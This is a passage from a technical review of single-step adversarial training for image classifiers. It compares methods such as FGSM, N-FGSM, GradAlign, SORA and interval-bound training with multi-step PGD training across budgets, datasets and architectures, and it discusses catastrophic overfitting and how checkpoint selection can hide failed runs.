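| FGSM | 73.76 ± 7.4% | 0.00 ± 0.00% |
| FGSM-RS | 72.18 ± 3.7% | 0.00 ± 0.00% |
| PGD-2 | 68.65 ± 5.83% | 9.92 ± 14.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 58.46 ± 0.22% | 28.88 ± 0.70% |
| PGD-2 with GradAlign | 61.38 ± 0.71% | 29.80 ± 0.42% |
| PGD-10 | 60.28 ± 0.50% | 33.24 ± 0.52% |

Two-step training has a spread larger than its mean because some runs collapsed and others did not. *Make Some Noise*, the 2022 paper that introduced N-FGSM, contains a similar sweep with three seeds. Its two-step runs scored 22.89 ± 15.26% at 14/255 and 9.60 ± 13.37% at 16/255. Those figures are consistent with one of the three runs collapsing at 14/255 and two at 16/255, with the remaining runs scoring about 34% and 28% respectively.

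Taking more than one step is therefore no guarantee against collapse. Ten-step training did not collapse at any budget in either sweep.

Two-step PGD training was stable at 12/255, where each step changes a pixel value by 6 levels, but failed at 14/255, where each step changes it by 7. Plain FGSM training also works with steps of up to 6 levels. This may be a coincidence, or two-step training may collapse when its first step is too long for the linear approximation.

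One remedy for a collapse is to keep the last good checkpoint before it. At a budget of 16/255, this early stopping gave FGSM-RS a robust accuracy of 22.24%, compared with 30.65% for ten-step training under the same rule. The saved network is only partly trained, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that its clean accuracy is often considerably lower too.

GradAlign, which penalizes a nonlinear loss, prevents the collapse but needs a larger weight as the budget grows, from 0.2 at 8/255 to 2.0 at 16/255. Choosing these two weights on the test set slightly inflated the results. The exact weight is not critical, since any value between 0.25 and 4 gave at least 26% robust accuracy at 16/255. Training remained stable even at 24/255 and 32/255, with robust accuracies of 17.07% and 12.93%. But clean accuracy at 32/255 was only 23%, and a network that always gives the same answer scores 10% on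 both clean and robust accuracy.

N-FGSM prevents collapse without a penalty, using noise that normally extends to twice the budget. *Make Some Noise* gives the root-mean-square change per pixel value as

$$\varepsilon\,\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{k^2}{3}}$$

when the noise extends to kε. With k = 2 and a budget of 16 levels, that is about 24 levels, compared with 16 for FGSM and 14 for FGSM-RS. N-FGSM thus trains stably on perturbations much longer than those that make FGSM collapse.

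The noise has to grow with the step size. In the paper's experiments at ε = 8/255 with noise up to ε, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.68% robust accuracy, while a step of 1.5ε gave zero. In plots made after training, N-FGSM's loss surface is nearly linear, much like GradAlign's. The paper suggests that strong noise regularizes the network toward linearity.

Published results conflict on how far this stability extends. *Make Some Noise* reports that N-FGSM does not collapse at 20/255 or 24/255, with robust accuracies of 20.62% and 15.3%. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, trained the same type of network for the same 30 epochs and found that N-FGSM does collapse at those budgets. Both results could be right if small differences in setup determine whether training collapses near the limit of stability.

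### The gap that remains without a collapse

The sweep in *Make Some Noise* most clearly shows how far a stable single-step method trails ten-step training. All networks below have 18 layers, and all scores are means of three CIFAR-10 runs.

| Budget | N-FGSM, PGD-50-10 | PGD-10 training, PGD-50-10 | Gap | N-FGSM, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 79.43% | 79.47% | 0.04 | 78.99% |
| 4/255 | 67.09% | 68.29% | 1.20 | 66.06% |
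| 6/255 | 56.62% | 58.85% | 2.23 | 53.94% |
| 8/255 | 48.12% | 51.33% | 3.21 | 44.36% |
| 10/255 | 41.56% | 45.02% | 3.46 | 36.73% |
| 12/255 | 36.43% | 39.93% | 3.50 | 30.45% |
| 14/255 | 32.11% | 36.02% | 3.91 | 25.08% |
| 16/255 | 27.67% | 32.22% | 4.55 | 19.00% |

According to the paper, the gap between PGD-10 and single-step methods grows with the perturbation size. Most of that growth occurs below 8/255. The gap hardly changes from 8/255 to 12/255, and from 12/255 to 16/255 it grows by only about two standard errors. As a share of PGD-10's accuracy, though, the gap grows from 6% at 8/255 to 14% at 16/255.

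On a wider 28-layer network, the gap grew from 3.05 points at 8/255 to 7.49 at 16/255. N-FGSM needed twice its usual noise at 16/255 on that network, which may have lowered its accuracy somewhat. But GradAlign also trailed by 6.2 points there, so the extra noise does not fully explain the gap.

The 4.55-point gap at 16/255 may understate the true difference. Compared with AutoAttack, PGD-50-10 overstates N-FGSM's robust accuracy by 0.4 points at 2/255, 3.8 at 8/255 and 8.7 at 16/255 (last column of the table). GradAlign's score also falls by more than 8 points at 16/255 when AutoAttack replaces PGD, both here and in the 2020 paper that introduced it. Neither paper gives an AutoAttack score for PGD-10 training at that budget. In Pan and Yao's benchmark at 8/255, weight-averaged PGD training lost less than most single-step methods did when AutoAttack replaced PGD. If the same is true at 16/255,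 the gap would be wider under AutoAttack.

#### What narrows it

A second gradient step helps only a little. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's runs at 16/255, with the GradAlign penalty preventing collapse in both cases, two-step training scored 0.9 points more than single-step training. Ten-step training without the penalty scored 3.4 points more than two-step training. That gap could come from the eight extra steps or from the absence of the penalty. At 8/255, where two-step training is stable without the penalty, adding it lowered the score by only 0.7 points. The two-step runs used the same penalty weight, 0.1, at both budgets, so the extra steps probably account for most of the 3.4 points, unless the penalty lowers the score much more at 16/255.

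Penalties on the network's outputs can close the gap at moderate budgets. *Make Some Noise* combined N-FGSM with the penalties from two earlier methods, GAT and NuAT, which discourage the outputs from changing when the image is perturbed. GAT measures this change by Euclidean distance and NuAT by a nuclear norm. With their own, weaker starting noise, GAT and NuAT had collapsed by 16/255, scoring 1.25% and 3.29%, but both stayed stable when combined with N-FGSM. The middle column shows the better of the two combinations at each budget.

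| Budget | N-FGSM | N-FGSM with an output penalty | PGD-10 training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 48.12% | 51.80% | 51.33% |
| 10/255 | 41.56% | 44.97% | 45.02% |
| 12/255 | 36.43% | 38.71% | 39.93% |
| 14/255 | 32.11% | 32.85% | 36.02% |
| 16/255 | 27.67% | 29.19% | 32.22% |

Under PGD-50-10, N-FGSM with a penalty matches ten-step training up to 10/255, then falls behind by 1.2 points at 12/255 and about 3 at 14/255 and 16/255. The penalty adds 3.7 points at 8/255 but only 1.5 at 16/255. LIET and Pan's guarded method also rely on output penalties, and their near-ties with weight-averaged PGD training are all at 8/255, so those results may not extend to larger budgets. Neither the PGD-10 networks here nor the PGD networks in those comparisons had such a penalty.

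Training at a larger budget than the one used for testing can also trade clean accuracy for robustness. N-FGSM trained at 12/255 and tested at 8/255 reached 50.23% robust accuracy, about 2 points more than when trained at 8/255. That removes two thirds of the gap to PGD-10, but clean accuracy falls from 80.58% to 71.46%. A single-step method that matches PGD-10's robust accuracy may therefore have lost clean accuracy to do so, and a useful comparison needs both figures.

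#### Possible causes

*Make Some Noise* attributes the gap partly to the size of the space that the attack must search, which PGD can explore more thoroughly. For a CIFAR-10 image, doubling the budget multiplies the volume of this space, a box around the image, by 2 to the power of 3,072. But volume alone cannot explain the gap, because if the loss were linear, FGSM would find its maximum at a corner of the box, however large the box was.

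The two-pixel example suggests that the direction of the step matters more than its size. Along the FGSM direction, both values change by the same amount t, and the gain is 1.2t − t², which peaks at 0.36 when t = 0.6. The best corner gains 0.84 at ε = 0.6 and 1.8 at ε = 1. A single-step method can therefore avoid stepping too far and still miss much stronger perturbations in another direction.

The 2020 corner test is consistent with this explanation, because at 8/255 PGD's advantage over FGSM came from choosing better corners. These papers describe no comparable test at 16/255.

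### Adjusting the step to the curvature

SORA, the 2026 method of Teymourian and colleagues, adjusts the step size during training. It treats the loss along the FGSM direction as a quadratic curve. Let g be the gradient before the step, p its sign, and g′ the gradient after a step of size α. The best step size along that direction is then

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha}{1 - \dfrac{p^{\top} g'}{\|g\|_1}}$$

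The fraction in the denominator equals 1 if the loss is linear, and falls as the slope along the step decreases. In the two-pixel example, a trial step of 0.1 changes the gradient from (1, 0.2) to (0.9, 0.1). The fraction is 1.0/1.2, so the formula gives α* = 0.6, exactly where the gain along that direction peaks.

SORA needs no additional gradient computation, because the backward pass that updates the weights can also supply g′. That pass comes after the perturbation step, so SORA applies the estimate to the next batch and smooths it with a running average. In practice, it replaces the α in the numerator with a constant, 0.02, and caps the result at 2ε. Each pixel value then moves by a random amount between zero and α*, so its average step equals ε when the cap applies.

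With these settings, SORA begins to shorten its steps when the fraction drops below 0.68 at a budget of 8/255, and below 0.84 at 16/255. A larger budget therefore makes it shorten its steps at milder curvature. Teymourian and colleagues trained models with SORA at four budgets on CIFAR-10 and evaluated them with PGD-10, a weaker attack than PGD-50-10.

| Budget | N-FGSM, clean | SORA, clean | N-FGSM, PGD-10 | SORA, PGD-10 |
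|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 87.40% | 87.85% | 66.44 ± 0.20% | 66.86 ± 0.30% |
| 8/255 | 79.05% | 79.90% | 48.73 ± 0.44% | 48.64 ± 0.44% |
| 12/255 | 69.36% | 72.18% | 37.54 ± 0.63% | 37.32 ± 0.42% |
| 16/255 | 61.20% | 67.66% | 29.23 ± 0.59% | 27.12 ± 0.36% |

Neither SORA nor N-FGSM collapsed. At 16/255, SORA is 2.1 points less robust than N-FGSM but 6.5 points more accurate on clean images. This looks more like a different balance between robust and clean accuracy than a step toward closing the gap with multi-step training, though the table has no PGD-trained network for comparison. Of two other single-step methods tested at the same budget, ATAS, which also adapts its step size, scored 8.86%, and MultiGrad, which combines gradients from several random points, scored zero.

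The same paper does compare SORA with multi-step training in a different experiment, which trains each network once, at 8/255, and tests it at several budgets. Against PGD at 9/255, SORA scored 43.97% and PGD-10 training scored 45.94%. At 17/255 the scores were 14.17% and 16.96%, while TRADES, the multi-step method with an output penalty, reached 20.05%. Networks trained at 8/255 are not the best at resisting attacks at 17/255, so these scores do not show how the methods would compare if trained at the larger budget. They do suggest that plain PGD training is not the strongest multi-step reference at that budget.

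### Training on an upper bound

Certified training avoids the weak-attack problem by using an upper bound on the worst-case loss. An attack gives only a lower bound, because it finds one harmful perturbation and another may be worse. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes the upper bound by starting with the range of values each pixel can take and working out, layer by layer, the range of each number inside the network. The worst combination of the final ranges gives a loss that no allowed perturbation can exceed.

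In the two-pixel example at ε = 0.6, IBP bounds the three terms separately by 0.6, 0.12 and 0.36, which sum to 1.08. The true maximum is lower, at 0.84, because the three terms cannot all reach their bounds at once. FGSM finds only 0.36. Training on the upper bound cannot cause catastrophic overfitting, because there is no attack for the network to adapt to. But the bound is loose and becomes looser with every layer, so training to lower it can reduce accuracy a lot.

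De Palma and colleagues tested whether such bounds could improve robustness to attacks rather than provable robustness, their usual purpose. One of their methods, Exp-IBP, multiplies the loss under N-FGSM by the IBP loss, each raised to a power:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{N-FGSM}}^{\,1-c}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{IBP}}^{\,c}$$

Setting c = 0 gives N-FGSM training, and setting c = 1 gives pure IBP training. The ForwAbs method instead adds a penalty to the N-FGSM loss, computed by passing the width of the input ranges through a copy of the network in which every weight is replaced by its absolute value. This takes one additional forward pass, while IBP takes about two.

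Their main comparison with multi-step training used a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a long schedule of 160 epochs. It includes AutoAttack results for multi-step training at budgets of 16/255 and 24/255. The scores are means of five runs with 95% confidence intervals.

| Training | Gradient steps in the attack | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure IBP | 0 | 29.43 ± 0.96% | 21.72 ± 0.68% | 16.73 ± 0.43% |
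| Exp-IBP | 1 | 38.44 ± 0.25% | 20.72 ± 1.54% | 14.79 ± 1.61% |
| ForwAbs | 1 | 37.92 ± 0.08% | 17.61 ± 0.38% | 14.39 ± 0.16% |
| N-FGSM | 1 | 37.76 ± 0.30% | 7.13 ± 11.43% | 0.23 ± 0.64% |
| PGD-5 | 5 | 37.32 ± 0.71% | 18.19 ± 0.32% | 11.47 ± 0.29% |
| PGD-10 | 10 | 40.14 ± 0.65% | 21.13 ± 0.60% | 15.14 ± 0.46% |

At 8/255, Exp-IBP trails PGD-10 by 1.7 points, a clear difference. At 16/255 and 24/255 it trails by 0.4 points or less, well within the noise, but the intervals are wide enough that at 16/255 it could still be nearly two points worse. N-FGSM without the IBP term collapsed in some runs at 16/255 and apparently in all of them at 24/255, so the IBP term prevents the collapse and removes most of the remaining gap.

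Pure IBP does even better at the two larger budgets. Its lead over PGD-10 is too small to be certain at 16/255 but clear at 24/255. Because IBP computes no attack, its success is evidence that robustness at large budgets does not require a multi-step attack, but not that one gradient step is enough.

These results also depend less on the evaluation attack than any other results at large budgets. For the Exp-IBP networks at 16/255, the bounds prove that 20.55% of test images are robust, and 20.72% withstand AutoAttack, so true robust accuracy lies between those figures. The bounds prove no robustness for the PGD-10 networks, whose measured robust accuracy of 21.13% could still fall under a stronger attack.

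The main limitation is network depth. At the start of training, the IBP loss is more than ten billion times larger on the usual 18-layer network than on the seven-layer one, and pure IBP training does not work on the deeper network with the usual recipe. On the 18-layer network, Exp-IBP and ForwAbs beat five-step training at 24/255 and took less time, but did not match ten-step training. With penalty weights tuned for 24/255, they also lost a lot of robust accuracy at 12/255. De Palma and colleagues chose the weights for robust accuracy alone, which lowered clean accuracy considerably, and found that other weights balanced the two better.

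Extra gradient steps may help even when training also uses the bounds. When De Palma and colleagues replaced N-FGSM with a five-step attack inside Exp-IBP, the seven-layer network's score at 24/255 rose from 14.79% to 16.45%. The two confidence intervals overlap, so five runs of each are not quite enough to confirm the gain.

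## Results across datasets and network architectures

Whether single-step training collapses at a given perturbation budget can depend on both the dataset and the network. With an 18-layer network, FGSM-RS reaches about 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. At the same budget, its robust accuracy is zero on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, and also zero on CIFAR-10 when the network is much wider.

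### House numbers

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained 18-layer networks on SVHN for 15 epochs with five seeds per method and evaluated them with PGD-50-10.

| Training | Clean, 8/255 | Robust, 8/255 | Robust, 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 91.40% | 0.04 ± 0.05% | 0.00% |
| FGSM-RS | 95.38% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Free training | 75.34% | 43.16 ± 12.3% | 18.50% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 92.36% | 42.08 ± 0.25% | 24.04 ± 0.31% |
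| PGD-2 | 92.68% | 47.28 ± 0.26% | 14.30 ± 13.34% |
| PGD-2 with GradAlign | 92.46% | 47.02 ± 0.83% | 31.26 ± 0.24% |
| PGD-10 | 91.92% | 52.08 ± 0.49% | 38.32 ± 0.38% |

On SVHN, GradAlign trails ten-step training by 10 points at 8/255, four times its deficit on CIFAR-10, and by 14 points at 12/255. The scores at 12/255 are also weaker than they look, because a network that gives the same answer for every image scores 18.5%. All five free-training runs produced such networks. GradAlign scores only 5.5 points higher than that, while ten-step training scores almost 20 points higher.

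GradAlign's runs were stable, so catastrophic overfitting does not explain the gap. On SVHN, a second gradient step with the penalty kept added 4.9 points at 8/255 and 7.2 at 12/255, but on CIFAR-10 it added only 0.9 points, even at 16/255. The two-step runs on SVHN also used a much smaller penalty weight, which may account for part of the gain.

The paper that introduced N-FGSM tested it on SVHN at several perturbation budgets with three seeds, again using PGD-50-10 for evaluation. N-FGSM did not collapse at any of these budgets.

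| Budget | N-FGSM | PGD-10 training | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 86.44% | 86.94% | 0.50 |
| 4/255 | 72.53% | 74.76% | 2.23 |
| 6/255 | 58.42% | 63.90% | 5.48 |
| 8/255 | 45.63% | 53.95% | 8.32 |
| 10/255 | 33.96% | 44.91% | 10.95 |
| 12/255 | 26.13% | 37.65% | 11.52 |

On CIFAR-10 with the same type of network, the gap stayed below 5 points up to 16/255, but on SVHN it was already above 5 points at 6/255.

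Andriushchenko and Flammarion report that single-step training fails more easily on SVHN than on CIFAR-10, but they do not explain why. Image size cannot be the reason, because both datasets have 32-by-32-pixel images and a full-budget perturbation therefore has the same Euclidean length on both. SVHN is not a harder classification task either, since an ordinary network gets 96% of its images right, compared with 94% on CIFAR-10.

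At 8/255, GradAlign needed a penalty weight of 2.5 on SVHN but only 0.2 on CIFAR-10, which suggests that the loss becomes nonlinear more easily on SVHN. This doesn't explain what about images of house numbers has this effect. Training on SVHN also required raising the perturbation budget gradually from zero over the first five epochs, because otherwise networks could end up predicting the same class for every image.

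### Wider, older and smaller networks

The N-FGSM paper also repeats its sweep with WideResNet-28-10, a 28-layer network whose layers are ten times the standard width. The table gives the largest budget at which no run collapsed, with budgets tested in steps of 2/255. An asterisk marks the largest budget tested.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 18-layer | CIFAR-10, wide | CIFAR-100, 18-layer | SVHN, 18-layer |
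|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 6/255 | 4/255 | 4/255 | 2/255 |
| FGSM-RS | 8/255 | 6/255 | 6/255 | 4/255 |
| PGD-2 | 12/255 | 12/255 | 12/255 | 6/255 |
| N-FGSM | 16/255* | 16/255* | 16/255* | 12/255* |
| PGD-10 | 16/255* | 16/255* | 16/255* | 12/255* |

These limits are approximate. Two-step training on SVHN at 8/255 was stable in all five of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's runs, but the N-FGSM paper reports 20.68 ± 18.56% for the same setting, so at least one of its three runs must have failed.

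Widening the network lowers the largest perturbation at which FGSM-RS works on CIFAR-10 from 8/255 to 6/255. Its robust accuracy at 8/255, the usual test setting, therefore falls from 46.08% to 0.00%. This considerably weakens the original claim of parity with multi-step training, because larger networks are usually more robust and so are a natural choice when robust accuracy matters.

Methods that remain stable benefit from the extra width. At 8/255, it raises the robust accuracy of N-FGSM by 1.4 points and that of ten-step training by slightly less.

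The wide network is harder to train on SVHN. At 8/255, N-FGSM reaches 40.50% robust accuracy, five points lower than on the smaller network, and GradAlign averages 24.70% with a standard deviation of 9 points. At 10/255 and 12/255, the GradAlign networks predict the same class for every input. A larger penalty weight and a smaller step size did not produce a competitive GradAlign network at 6/255 or above.

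The N-FGSM paper lists 53.95% for ten-step training of the wide network on SVHN at 8/255. That figure, its standard deviation and the clean accuracy are identical to those of the 18-layer network, and the scores at the other budgets are identical or nearly identical. The two sets of results probably come from the same runs, in which case the paper has no ten-step reference for the wide network on SVHN.

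Plain FGSM training works better on VGG-16, an older design without the skip connections of a ResNet. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it reached 44.0% on VGG-16, close to N-FGSM's 44.3%, but scored zero on the 18-layer ResNet. At 10/255, it collapsed on VGG-16 too. The paper gives no multi-step scores for VGG-16.

Shallow networks can also collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 10/255 to train a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, and it collapsed around epoch 6. One of the filters had become an edge detector that strongly amplified pixel noise.

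The network applies each filter to every small patch of the image and then sets negative outputs to zero, so the gradient flows only through patches with a positive output. On clean images, this filter's output was negative for most patches. Random noise within the budget turned nearly half of them positive. Suppose a share a of patches is active for the clean image, b for the noisy one and c for both. For a network with one filter and equal output weights, the gradient alignment is

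$$\cos = \frac{c}{\sqrt{a\,b}}$$

If 2% of patches are active before the noise is added and 50% after, the alignment is at most 0.02/√(0.02 × 0.5) = 0.2. The gradient at the clean image then poorly approximates the gradient elsewhere in the box, so FGSM fails.

Setting the filter to zero raised the four-filter network's alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks. Wide networks might fail earlier because they have more filters that can develop this way, but that is a guess.

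### When a few pixels carry the gradient

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, propose a cause that could vary between datasets. FGSM changes every pixel value by the full budget, even where the gradient is close to zero and a little noise could reverse its sign. If a few pixel values carry most of the gradient, most of the FGSM perturbation rests on such unreliable signs. They measure this concentration with a participation ratio, adapted from quantum mechanics:

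$$\text{PR} = \left(\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}\right)^2$$

For an image with d pixel values, the participation ratio (PR) is d if all the gradient components are equally large and 1 if only one is nonzero. The cosine of the angle between the gradient and the FGSM perturbation is √(PR/d), so the angle grows as the gradient becomes concentrated in fewer components. In a CIFAR-10 run with the wide network, the ratio fell sharply when catastrophic overfitting began. The timing fits the theory, but the concentration could also be a result of the overfitting.

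Their method, lᵖ-FGSM, changes pixel values less where the gradient is small:

$$\delta_i = \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{q-1}, \qquad \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{q}=1$$

When q = 1 (p = ∞), this is FGSM. For gradients of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1 and q = 1.5, the changes are 0.91ε, −0.57ε and 0.41ε, whereas FGSM would change each value by ε in magnitude. The adaptive version still takes only one gradient step, but it chooses q separately for each image and raises it when the gradient is concentrated.

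A fixed p does not carry over between datasets. At 8/255, training on CIFAR-10 stayed stable up to a p of about 16–32, while training on CIFAR-100 failed from 16 upward. SVHN training stayed stable at higher values than CIFAR-10 training, which is surprising because FGSM collapses early on SVHN. But Mehouachi and Jabari used an 18-layer network for SVHN and the wide one for both CIFAR datasets, so the network may explain the difference. The adaptive version also needs tuning. Its one parameter sets how far to reduce the angle between the perturbation and the gradient, and Mehouachi and Jabari chose 1% for CIFAR-10 and 10% for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

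With a noisy start and a penalty for inconsistent outputs, the method scored 49.62% against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 under the FastAT protocol, averaged over three seeds. This is about 0.9 points below weight-averaged PGD training and close to LIET. However, the basic method was designed to avoid both the noise and the penalty, so the score is weak evidence of how well the adaptive step works on its own.

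### ImageNet

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and networks usually process its images at 224 by 224 pixels, which gives 49 times as many pixel values as a CIFAR-10 image. Most experiments use ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, and smaller budgets. Wong and colleagues based their claim for ImageNet on a comparison with free training:

| Budget | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-50-10) | Hours |
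|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | FGSM-RS | 60.90% | 43.43% | 12 |
| 2/255 | Free training | 64.37% | 43.28% | 52 |
| 4/255 | FGSM-RS | 55.45% | 30.18% | 12 |
| 4/255 | Free training | 60.42% | 31.08% | 52 |

Robust accuracy is nearly equal, but FGSM-RS loses 3.5 to 5 points of clean accuracy. The training recipes also differ. FGSM-RS ran for 15 epochs in half precision, starting with small images and moving to larger ones. Half precision alone would have cut free training to 39 hours, but adding the other speedups made free training's results worse.

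Free training is also not a substitute for PGD training, because it updates the weights after every gradient and so never takes several steps against a fixed network.

Later ImageNet experiments compare single-step methods with each other. The left half of the table below shows robust accuracy in runs by Andriushchenko and Flammarion. The right half comes from Mehouachi and Jabari, who took every score except their own from the N-FGSM paper.

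| Training | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42.1% | 30.6% | 20.6% | 38.21% | 25.86% | 0.08% |
| FGSM-RS | 41.1% | 27.8% | 0.1% | 36.86% | 25.12% | 16.49% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 41.4% | 30.5% | 20.3% | – | – | – |
| N-FGSM | – | – | – | 38.07% | 26.28% | 17.12% |
| lᵖ-FGSM | – | – | – | 37.94% | 28.35% | 19.79% |

At 2/255 and 4/255, nothing collapses and plain FGSM is at least as robust as FGSM-RS, so a random start brings no benefit. The results at 6/255 are inconsistent, with FGSM-RS collapsing in one half and plain FGSM in the other.

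Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw FGSM-RS fail after about three epochs, while training still used small images. The N-FGSM experiments kept the image size constant. This difference might explain the reversal, but so might chance, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat their runs with other seeds because it would have taken too much computation.

The training recipe also affects runs that do not collapse. Plain FGSM at 2/255 differs by almost 4 points between the two halves, which is more than the gap between any two methods within either half at that budget. During debugging, the N-FGSM researchers accidentally changed the learning-rate schedule and found that N-FGSM improved at 4/255 and 6/255, while FGSM and FGSM-RS did not. lᵖ-FGSM's lead of 2 to 3 points over N-FGSM at those budgets could therefore be partly due to its different optimizer and learning rate.

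The Euclidean length of a perturbation is useful for comparing attacks on one dataset, but it does not predict which budgets will make plain FGSM training collapse on different datasets. Training collapses on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 but not on ImageNet at 2/255, even though a full-budget perturbation is 1.75 times as long on ImageNet.

None of these experiments includes a PGD-trained network, so they cannot show whether single-step training matches multi-step training on ImageNet. The small gaps on CIFAR-10 and SVHN at 2/255 make a large gap on ImageNet at that budget seem unlikely, but safe budgets differ too much between datasets to be sure.

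The missing run would not take very much compute. Based on the number of paired forward and backward passes, the 12-hour recipe would take about 18 hours with two-step PGD and 67 hours with ten-step PGD on the same machine with four consumer graphics cards.

### A 100-class subset of ImageNet

Gui and colleagues compared single-step and multi-step methods on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. They trained ResNet-18 for 50 epochs with a perturbation budget of 8/255, which is larger than in the full ImageNet experiments. Their single-step method, ETA, starts from a running average of earlier perturbations, softens the labels as training progresses, and penalizes differences between the outputs for clean and perturbed images.

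The multi-step baselines are MART, which treats misclassified images differently in the loss, and LAS-AWP, which also perturbs the network's weights during training. The CW (Carlini and Wagner) attack optimizes differences between logits instead of cross-entropy.

| Training | Gradient steps | Clean accuracy | PGD-50 | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | One | 54.62% | 25.34% | 23.74% |
| N-FGSM | One | 61.52% | 33.52% | 30.98% |
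| ETA | One | 63.90% | 39.86% | 33.72% |
| MART | Several | 64.80% | 37.96% | 35.12% |
| LAS-AWP | Several | 64.52% | 40.18% | 35.46% |

Under PGD-50, the single-step method ETA beats MART by 1.9 points and nearly ties with LAS-AWP, but under CW it trails MART by 1.4 points and LAS-AWP by 1.7. ETA also looked better under PGD on Tiny-ImageNet, where it led LAS-AWP by 1.3 points under PGD-50 but trailed it by 1.0 under AutoAttack.

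ETA comes close to two strong multi-step methods, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of gradient steps, because all three methods use different losses and Gui and colleagues did not include ordinary PGD training. N-FGSM, which adds no penalty, trails LAS-AWP by 6.7 points under PGD-50, but part of that gap may come from the additions to LAS-AWP.

### Tested and untested combinations

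The table summarizes how thoroughly these experiments and the earlier ones on MNIST, CIFAR and Tiny-ImageNet compare single-step training with PGD training. The last column gives the strongest evaluation that covers both.

| Dataset | Network | Budgets | PGD reference under a similar recipe | Strongest shared evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Small convolutional | 0.3 | 40 steps | Exact verification, at 0.1 only |
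| CIFAR-10 | 18-layer | 1/255 to 16/255 | 10 steps | AutoAttack at 8/255, otherwise PGD |
| CIFAR-10 | Seven-layer convolutional | 8/255, 16/255, 24/255 | 5 and 10 steps | AutoAttack |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 2/255 to 16/255 | 10 steps | PGD |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 4/255 to 16/255 | None | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 18-layer | 2/255 to 16/255 | 10 steps | AutoAttack at 8/255, otherwise PGD |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10 | 2/255 to 16/255 | 10 steps | PGD |
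| Tiny-ImageNet | 18-layer | 8/255 | Several steps | AutoAttack |
| SVHN | 18-layer | 1/255 to 12/255 | 10 steps | PGD |
| SVHN | WideResNet-28-10 | 2/255 to 12/255 | Doubtful | – |
| ImageNet-100 | 18-layer | 8/255 | None, only MART and LAS-AWP | – |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 2/255, 4/255, 6/255 | None | – |

The near-ties with PGD training for LIET and Pan's guarded method all come from 18-layer networks. These methods might also close the much larger gap on SVHN, but the SVHN comparisons above do not include them. For wide networks and SVHN, a useful first check would be to run AutoAttack on both single-step and multi-step trained networks, since evaluation with PGD tends to favor single-step training.

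All the networks in the table are convolutional. A vision transformer instead divides an image into patches and learns how much each patch should influence the others. Given the difference between VGG-16 and ResNet-18, a safe budget may not carry over to such a different design. Mehouachi and Jabari suggest that smooth activation functions such as GELU, which many transformers use, could help make the loss locally convex, as their analysis assumes, but their experiments use only convolutional networks.

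## Failed runs and the cost of preventing them

Some single-step methods match the robustness of PGD training in one run and produce a network with almost no robustness in the next. Pan's guarded method has this problem without its guard. Of four CIFAR-10 runs with different seeds, two averaged 50.67% under AutoAttack, slightly above the 50.49% of weight-averaged PGD training, and the other two collapsed to about 7.5%. The mean of all four is 29.1%, which is far from the score of any single run.

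Single-step training without safeguards can produce a network as robust as a PGD-trained one, and it did in two runs. It still does not match multi-step training as a method, because someone who trains once and uses the result seems to have about an even chance of getting a useless network. A paper that reports only the successful runs shows that the method can match multi-step training, but not how often, so it should also report the share of runs that failed.

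### How the best checkpoint hides a collapse

When Pan retrained plain FGSM under the protocol of Pan and Yao's benchmark, it collapsed with all three seeds, at epochs 19–21 of 100. The benchmark's own score for plain FGSM, 37.28 ± 0.30% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, is low but does not suggest a collapse, and its spread is smaller than N-FGSM's.

The benchmark evaluates the checkpoint with the best validation score, so a network that collapses at epoch 20 can still be scored on its weights from before the collapse. Weight averaging also hides failures, because the averaged weights often collapse later than the latest weights or not at all. Pan found from the benchmark's published curves that the latest weights collapsed in 11 of 63 CIFAR-10 runs (21 methods with three seeds each). That is about one run in six, far more than the final scores suggest. The averaged weights never collapsed in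 seven of those 11 runs, and in the other four they collapsed 6 to 24 epochs after the latest weights.

Checkpoint selection can have this effect without averaging. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's 2020 runs, early stopping raised plain FGSM's score from 0.02% to 36.35%. An early checkpoint usually also has low clean accuracy. In the benchmark, plain FGSM's clean accuracy of 69.17% is the lowest of the 21 methods and 11.5 points below LIET's.

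Selecting the best checkpoint is fair in itself, since PGD training also benefits from it and the saved network has the measured robustness. But the best checkpoint's score doesn't show how the rest of the run went. Reporting the score of the final epoch's weights alongside it would fix this.

### What the seed spreads show

A large spread between seeds often means that some runs failed. On CIFAR-10, weight-averaged PGD training has a standard deviation of 0.15 points over three runs, while FGSM-RS scores 43.09 ± 5.33% and ELLE 32.46 ± 25.27%. ELLE's figures are consistent with one of three runs having failed.

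The means and standard deviations for FGSM-RS are consistent with two runs near 46% and one near 37%. Plain FGSM also scores 37%, so the third FGSM-RS run may have collapsed too, in which case its score comes from an early checkpoint. The PGD-10 results are also consistent with two runs near 52% and one near 43%, about the same as plain FGSM. These per-run scores are inferred, but they show how checkpoint selection can turn a total failure into a moderately low score.

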